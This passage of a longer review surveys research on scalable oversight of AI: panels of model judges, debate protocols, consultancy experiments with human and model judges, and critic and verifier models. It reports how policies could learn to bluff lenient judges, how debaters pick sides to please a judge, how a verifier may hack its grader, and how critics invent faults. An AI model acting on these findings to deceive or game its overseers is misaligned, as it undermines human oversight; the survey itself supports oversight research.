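| Error correlation | Majority is right | All three are wrong | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.68 | 80.6% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% |

A vote among copies of one model adds practically nothing. The last column is more worrying, because it shows that when judges are near-copies, their unanimous verdict is wrong almost as often as a single judge's. A developer who sees three judges agree will still be tempted to treat the matter as settled, which would be reasonable if the judges were independent.

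The formula closely matched real panels' results, usually to within a percentage point. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Some of the overlap in their errors may come from shared habits of judging, such as being swayed by the order of the answers. Even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers.

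### Judges from different companies

Model judges from different companies and with different designs can still make the same errors, so mixing them may not supply the different viewpoints that Longino asked for. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts. They took the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev had been most confident, on material such as learners' essays and chatbot dialogues, and compared them with the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The three models gave Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time. Given each model's general habits, the rate would have been about 50% if their errors were independent. The panel's median verdict repeated Jev's error in 82 of the 84 cases.

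Many of these "errors" are open to dispute. Several people had rated the material in 72 of the cases, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of them, so the judges may have held a defensible view that differed from the average rating. Disagreement among raters is a weaker explanation for the errors on medical advice, because 11 of the 12 confident errors there concerned replies on which the physicians were unanimous. The three models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 were expected.

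More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors in the main sample. Across the whole study, no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why the judges agree so much. The judges may have learned from similar text, or they may all read the written criteria literally while human raters apply unwritten conventions. For example, an essay by a fifteen-year-old learning English looks weak compared with a native speaker's but decent compared with other learners', and the criteria didn't specify which comparison to use.

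Without an answer key, a developer can't directly tell whether the judges agree because they are all right or because they are making the same mistake. Correlations between their errors on questions with known answers give some warning, but these may not hold for harder questions. A judge also faces no penalty for missing an error that the rest of the panel misses.

### When deliberation helps

Members of a scientific community argue as well as vote, and results for panels of model judges that argue are mixed. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of three small judges that gave independent verdicts on whether an answer was correct, then criticised one another and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested, even though the judges were given the correct answer for comparison. Simple voting among three good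 judges raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues saw large improvements when a weak judge debated a strong one. A small Qwen3 model paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weak judge at best matched the strong one. The software also counted unreadable early replies as votes for one of the two answers, and nobody can now tell how much of the improvement came from that.

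Panels have succeeded most clearly at a different task, finding the faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), each juror first listed faults on its own, naming the step and quoting the evidence. A moderator that couldn't see the problem or the solution then ran a discussion, choosing which juror spoke and which disagreement to take up. A panel of five smaller open models scored 80.8, compared with 65.4 for its best juror, on a scale of 0 to 100 that counts missed faults and false alarms equally. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, 13 points more than the best copy.

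That seems at odds with the finding that copies of one model share nearly all their errors. The explanation is probably partly that looking for faults differs from voting on a verdict. A long proof offers many places to look, and the same model may notice different things each time it reads one. If it has an independent 50% chance of catching a particular fault on each of three readings, it will catch the fault at least once 87.5% of the time, but on a majority of the readings only 50% of the time. In this study, majority voting missed between 37% and 62% of the faulty steps. Pooling everything that any juror had found captured most of the benefit, though discussion beat pooling on four of the six panels.

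One valid objection can refute a proof, however many judges missed it, so it makes sense to collect objections instead of counting votes. This works when a judge can point to a faulty step and others can check the objection. It would help less with the essay grades, where all the judges misread the standard in the same way and none had an objection. A panel also gained little when one member was much better than the others. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone and 84.4 with four other models.

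The researchers also tested whether the objections could improve an answer, as Mill thought criticism should. They collected 877 solutions in which a panel had found faults and had the model that wrote them try again. Of the original solutions, 57.6% had reached the right answer. The model got 71.2% right when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when it was also told what was wrong with each step and how serious the fault was.

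## Debates between models before human judges

A juror model is neither rewarded for finding a fault in a proof nor penalized for missing one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making the search for faults a contest. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum, so a model that makes a false claim loses if its opponent can expose it. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

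### Why a lie should lose

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of any of this alone, but can follow each step. Because each reply has to answer the one before it, the debate leaves out most of what anyone could say about the two places. If both debaters are good, the result of this one line of argument is still evidence about the others. Similarly, an amateur Go player can watch two professionals play one game, count the score, and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

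The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question, but they give a mathematical example in which it does. Suppose Alice gives the wrong number of primes below a billion. Bob asks how many of them lie in the lower half. Whatever she answers, her count must be wrong for at least one half, so Bob picks that half and asks the same question about it. After about 30 halvings only one number is left, and the judge can catch the lie by doing little more than adding the counts and checking whether that number is prime.

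Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. They treat the result as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms.

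A debater who loses after saying "certainly" gets the same penalty as one who loses after saying "probably", unless the judge chooses to penalize confident errors more. The judge must also be able to see some of the evidence, because arguing about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can name the wrong half only if he can count the primes himself. Suppose instead that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't produce the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob knows this but can't tell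 which one, and if he guesses right, she divides that range into ten more. A judge who sees him fail to find the error will probably side with her.

Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experimental debates. An earlier theoretical solution required Alice to write out her whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up the brevity that made debate attractive.

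In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities rather than find the false one. For the ten ranges, he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks a true claim, Bob's estimate was only 10 points too low, so she gains little. If she divides that range into ten again, his error shrinks to about 1 point. She also earns a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate of her main claim supports it, but she doesn't get it here because he has said that the number isn't prime.

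In this version, stated confidence affects the loss. Bob loses points equal to the gap between his probability and the result whenever Alice names the right direction. That formula encourages a lone forecaster to claim false certainty (see the section on calibration rewards), but an opponent removes the incentive. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true and Bob says 100%, Alice answers "too high" and gains 40 points on average. If he says 60%, she gains nothing on average in either direction. The scheme works much like the market scoring rule, under which a trader profits by correcting someone else's overconfidence.

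Each round counts for more than the one before, and a person judges only the small claim that remains at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can, on average, prevent it from gaining an advantage, even when nobody can find the flaw in its argument. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only under two further conditions. It must have the correct answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and its argument must be stable, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims make the conclusion only slightly less certain.

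Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. They are no longer a majority if 2 of those 8 are flawed. If nobody knows which 2, each of the 8 has a 25% chance of being flawed. The conclusion is fairly stable because it takes that much doubt about each supporting study to overturn it. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps is much more delicate. If one step is wrong and nobody knows which, the proof fails even though the doubt about each step is only 0.1%.

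An honest prover can lose when her argument is unstable, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. A speaker whose claim nobody can check therefore tends to lose. This is the safer outcome, but a developer who used the protocol would also discourage some true claims.

The result is purely theoretical so far. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability that affected the main theorem. The estimator's computation grows very fast with the number of smaller claims in each round. The proven limit on that computation includes a factor of 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also assumes the human judge's final verdict is correct, however small the claim, so it offers no protection against a judge with a consistent bias.

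### Why hidden texts favoured debate

Most experiments have used free-form debate, in which the debaters write a few short speeches each and nobody divides the question into parts. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary chat has the same form, with a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right half the time.

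In some early tests, people judged debates about long stories they had no time to read, and debates of one or two turns did not help them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then ran longer debates in which the debaters could read and quote the whole story, while the judge saw little more than the quotations. Judges did better with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Many of their errors in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

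A story hidden from the judge suits debate very well. The judge starts near chance, knowing nothing about the story, and software checks that each quotation is real, so a debater can choose a misleading sentence but can't invent one. Irving and colleagues' only experiment also prevented debaters from inventing evidence. Two programs argued about a handwritten digit by showing a simple classifier six of its pixels, which they could choose but not change. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In both cases the judge sees part of the ground truth unaltered, which wouldn't be guaranteed if a debater could cite a drug trial that never took place.

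Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Without a hidden text, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found no benefit from debate on code and logic when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

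### Ten subjects that few people know well

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with 507 human participants and no hidden text. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, black hole images and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in each pair. For instance, participants had to decide whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had paid for research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable.

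Participants first said what they believed about the general subject, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. This let the researchers include roughly equal numbers of people who started out right and wrong. Each person then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a statement in three speeches of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy, which defended one of the two statements. Everyone then answered again.

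| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

Debating models and a single consulted model corrected about the same share of people, but the debates misled fewer. Four people gave up a right answer after reading a debate, compared with 18 after consulting a single model. The presence of an opponent seems to have protected people from persuasive falsehoods more than it helped them discover the truth.

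Even so, 57.6% is a low score, and in a group of 92 it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is a firmer result, because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A developer who used these verdicts for training would still reward the wrong debater more than two times in five.

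People who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% correct to 44.4%, and people who began with a true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. The first group gained more, but most of them still chose the false statement after the debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

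Carro and colleagues also formed trios of people who had read the same debate but never met, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the 72 trios before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result for human judges in the study, but each increase amounts to only two trios. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, since individuals in the groups that supplied the trios were already right about 59% of the time after reading it.

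The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the subjects checked them. Each question depends on a single fact, whereas many claims that people can't check depend on long reasoning. The debaters also had to defend whatever statement they received and were not trained on the verdicts, so the study tests whether judges can find the truth, not whether losing debates makes a model more truthful.

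### What happened to confidence

Consultancy, in which people questioned a model for three rounds, raised their average confidence by 16 points, more than debate did, but slightly fewer of them were right afterward. That should worry anyone who relies on a single chatbot.

After reading a debate, people were right more often when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues combined the people in the table who had read a debate with others who had read one before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of their judgments were right, rising to 74% for judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% for those at 85 or more. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and discard the hesitant ones, though only 27.6% of judgments had a confidence of 85 or more. The people who made these judgments were still overconfident, since they were right only three times in four.

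Discussing the debate with other people raised participants' confidence without improving their accuracy. After three to ten minutes of online chat about what they had read, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Counting independent votes looks like a better use of several judges than asking them to agree.

### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so developers would like models to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues had models weaker than the debaters judge the same debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined from 85% to 79% after debates, a drop that chance might explain, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy.

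These models could already answer most of the questions correctly. To get judges that started with false beliefs, as many of the human judges had, the researchers told the models what to believe or altered their internal activity to make them resemble a particular character. The characters included an astronomer, who would probably hold true beliefs about the subjects, and someone afraid of flying, who might hold false ones.

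One of the steepest declines was in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that the researchers had pushed towards the well-informed characters. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% before the debates to 28.4% after them, while its average confidence rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3. This is an extreme case, because the alteration had damaged the model's knowledge, but the unaltered Gemma's accuracy also fell, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

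The arguments may have had little effect on the verdicts. The unaltered Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the speech for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, so it mostly favoured whichever side it read first. A policy trained on its verdicts would gain more from speaking first than from being right, unless the developer presented every debate in both orders and rewarded only consistent wins. The other small models had a similar bias, but Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear sign of it.

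Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges knew little about exascale computers and could learn from the speeches. A skilful argument against facts a model already knows can only make its judgment less accurate. If this is right, Gemma's failure is weaker evidence about judges facing questions beyond their knowledge than it seems. But the researchers didn't run a test that varied only how much the judges knew, and they call the explanation tentative.

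Discussion helped panels of model judges only when the judges differed from one another. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models and given varied personas scored 58.3% before discussing a debate they had read and 64.3% after. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after discussion. When trios of copies had to agree and most members held a true general belief, the share reaching the right answer fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A copy in the minority was far more likely to change its answer than one in the majority, whichever side was right.

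### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources, and the judges could question them. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

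Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views of the pandemic. Consultancy lowered accuracy slightly overall, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, while people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. They could still be persuaded of a well-argued falsehood about a detail. In 76 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone with mainstream views who had begun with the right one, and in 46 of those sessions the person gave up the right answer.

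Rahman and colleagues also computed a Brier score, where lower is better, for the judges' final confidence. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which judges heard only one side. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies. In both conditions, they were most overconfident when they felt most certain.

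Rahman and colleagues' judges held stronger opinions than Carro and colleagues' did, but both studies found that debate improved on people's first answers and that consultancy did not. Their results for model judges differed. When Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and told the debaters about them, the models were right 78.5% of the time after debates, more often than the people were. Carro and colleagues' model judges with assigned beliefs gained much less from debate, which may be because their instructions fixed the false beliefs more firmly. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so their evidence about people comes from COVID-19 claims alone.

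### Trusting a model that is usually right

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat. Real chatbots are right more often, and their users know it. In open consultancy, the model gives the answer it considers best, so a judge who accepts every answer is right as often as the model is. An oversight method is useful only if it makes judges right more often than that. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model, and the debate results above don't include one.

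Their own attempts failed. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so even with this minimal debate they did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answers.

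In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave their own estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was right most of the time. Half of them also received suggestions from the model on how to check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants reached 73% with the suggestions and 74% without.

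Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. One possible reason, based on their written explanations, is that several looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggested lines of research would have helped a non-expert find its errors.

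Debate should counter this habit, because an opponent has a reason to point out contradicting evidence that the judge would miss. That may explain why so few of Carro and colleagues' readers abandoned a right answer. But their readers didn't know which side a trusted model favoured. If a judge has already seen a chatbot's answer, the debater who attacks it must overcome the judge's trust in the chatbot as well as the argument for the answer. If the opponent finds nothing, as with the 600-digit number, a judge with this habit will become more certain of the false claim.

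### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

A lie is a claim that the speaker believes to be false. If a debater is sincerely wrong, it may defend its error as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore tested whether models argue better for their own opinions. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions, and selected the 145 on which every model kept its answer when the question was reworded. They treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

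Debaters won more often when they defended what they believed, which partly supports the idea that lying is harder. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones that went against the model's belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' opinions, which would explain both results. Models learn from similar text, so the judge probably also finds a position plausible if four other models hold it, even when the argument for it is worse. In that case the debaters won because they agreed with the judge, and a false belief that all the models hold would have the same advantage.

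The debaters could also choose their side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers had written this description to clash with the model's own belief, and the debaters tended to choose the side the judge seemed likely to favour. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might argue for revenge after reading that its judge was vindictive. People in the 1989 accountability experiment did much the same when they knew their partner's politics. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, so the choice gained the debaters nothing, but it could earn a reward in training against a judge with real preferences.

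## A single critic advising a weak judge

In most of the debate experiments above, one model had to defend a false statement, and the judge read several speeches from each side. In a simpler arrangement, one model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether the critic improves the judge's verdicts.

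### What the critic changed

The proposers worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where a program had to pass hidden tests, and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic had no hidden text to quote. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed.

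Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, the average of a score for recognising right answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. Each score is twice the number of answers the judge correctly put in a category, divided by the number it put there plus the number that belonged there. If 70 answers in 100 are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, the average of 82% (140/170) for right answers and 0% for wrong ones.

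In each of the five pairings, the same model served as both proposer and critic. The percentages show the share of problems each model solved on its own.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
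| Programming | gpt-oss-120b (68%) | gpt-oss-20b (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The first three gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The last two results are consistent with no effect, but also with a gain of 3 to 5 points.

The critic helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. In the three pairings that gained, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. The drop was much larger as a share of wrong answers alone. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of wrong programs when it heard only the proposer and 33% when it also heard the critic. The rate fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5. Judges rejected right answers no more often with the critic than without it.

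In the full debates, the proposer gave an answer, and then the proposer and critic each spoke twice. When the researchers showed the judge only the answer and the critic's first statement, macro-F1 didn't measurably change, and in the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The shorter version cost between a quarter and a half as much in those pairings. In a smaller test on the programming problems, the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant that defended its own answer. This didn't clearly help one judge and made the other worse. An independent objection therefore seems to matter more than additional argument.

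### Why accepting wrong answers teaches bluffing

Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem. It can report that it has no solution and earn 0 points, or submit a program with a confident explanation and earn 1 point if the judge accepts it. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B as the judge accepted about 95% of correct programs and 61% of wrong ones. Submitting a program therefore earns 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.64 points on average, so training will make bluffs more common.

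Even with the critic, bluffing still earns 0.39 points, more than honesty does. But if each rejected program also loses a point, bluffing averages +0.29 points without the critic and −0.22 with it. The critic gets enough bluffs rejected for the penalty to discourage bluffing. Rejecting a right answer is also a mistake, but it only withholds reward from good work and never rewards a false claim.

This is only a calculation, since Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on the verdicts. As in debate, an error stated hesitantly would lose as much as one stated confidently.

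### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its criticism.

To test the first condition, they compared the critic's verdicts with those the judge gave after seeing only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where criticism helped. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. A more obvious measure, comparing each model's skill at checking answers with its skill at producing them, didn't predict the results. Every model was better at checking, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

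For the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. The judges that gained had done so at least 88% of the time, with or without a critic. The rate fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20b when a critic took part, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

One problem asked for a program that builds a tree of points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. With three points, no total below 5 is possible, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic objected to the limit, the judge worked out the smallest total itself, wrote a test case that neither the proposer nor the critic had tried, and rejected the program.

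In a problem from the gpt-oss pairing, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish either condition, and Elasky and colleagues themselves call the first a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the results can't show whether one of them would be enough. Those three pairings were also the most capable, and stronger models may simply make better use of criticism. Even a measure unrelated to the results would rank the right three pairings highest one time in ten by chance.

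They found better support for it within a single pairing. When they gave the same programming transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the original without the critic and about the same with it. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the gain, to 7.3 points, again because the judge did better without the critic. About half of the 14.0-point gain therefore came from instructions that had handicapped the judge.

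There is less evidence for the second condition. The judges that improved with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic, and they could have matched its score by copying its verdicts. Claude's reading of the transcripts suggests that they did more than copy, but no person checked that reading. A critic that sometimes gave deliberately bad advice would provide a better test. The critics in this experiment could agree with the proposer and were not rewarded for winning.

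### Invented faults

Critics also object to correct answers. In the five pairings, they objected to between 1% and 3% of the correct puzzle answers and between 4% and 16% of the correct programs. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped the step that lowers a running count, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty calculation.

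Researchers have known about this problem since the first critic models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who could read the criticism found about 50% more flaws. The critic had to name a fault even in a perfect summary, so the researchers used a separate score to estimate whether there was anything to criticise. They also found signs of the opposite problem, in which models could recognise flawed answers but could not say what was wrong.

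*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained on code in which paid programmers had planted bugs. It caught more of these bugs than programmers from the same pool, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. However, models that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without it. The researchers also tried it on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT objected to one of these, people who read the objection found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second raters without its help found one in 6% of such answers, so the objections were informative, though most didn't reveal a serious problem.

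OpenAI later trained a code reviewer that can open a whole project and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) treats a comment as worth making if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug would save an hour, the reviewer should comment when it is more than 21% sure the bug is real. If catching it would save only 10 minutes, the reviewer should be more than 75% sure. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments.

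Trębacz and colleagues think more false alarms are acceptable from a critic used only in training, since no programmer has to read them. But they warn that a model trained to score well with such a critic may learn to write overly cautious code.

Rewarding a critic only for the right verdict can encourage it to invent faults. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a random guess between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time, and the critic then earns full reward for reasoning that may be nonsense. DeepSeek had this problem while training a verifier to grade mathematical proofs. The verifier earned 1 point for matching the experts' grade, even if it failed a bad proof for an error that wasn't there.

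In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the remedy, a second model that checks whether the faults the verifier reports exist and justify its grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, so a right grade with a worthless explanation received no reward. The average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate. But the verifier had been trained to raise this same model's ratings, so some of the rise may be judge hacking.

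Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared models' criticism with experts' notes on 888 proofs, chosen because they were hard to judge. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for an adequate reason, and it rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 3.6% of the valid proofs and 37.9% of the invalid ones. The researchers also trained a verifier that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every reading does. This catches more errors, but if each reading independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, all eight would reject about a third of them. To counter this bias toward rejection, the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the verifier's training as examples of valid work.

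Models that criticise their own answers mostly make the opposite mistake and miss errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that marked 4% of its mathematics answers wrong when 29% were. After training that rewarded accurate self-criticism, it marked 21% wrong.

Entire scientific papers are a harder test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies. The best system in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. Two small models fine-tuned for reviewing found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they had been trained on.

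### When the judge cannot check the criticism

Misreported sources were the hardest errors to find in the astrophysics papers. The one system that always had to fetch and read the cited papers found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%.

A judge without access to the evidence has the same difficulty with a critic. If the critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge can run the program on it. If the critic says that a drug trial excluded pregnant women, a judge that can't read the trial has to decide which model to believe. The second condition then fails, because the judge can only take the criticism on trust. A developer can't measure the first condition either, because that requires questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could break a vague question into small claims that a judge can check, such as that an experiment's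 design is flawed, but they haven't tested this.

An earlier pilot by the same team suggests what might happen when proposer and critic share a mistake. Elasky and Nakasako let both participants choose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. (On one set of programming tasks, the team later put much of the blame on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions.)

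Human judges may not solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple assistance had helped people judge a model's answers. They concluded that the people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

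## Training a model by debate at Google DeepMind

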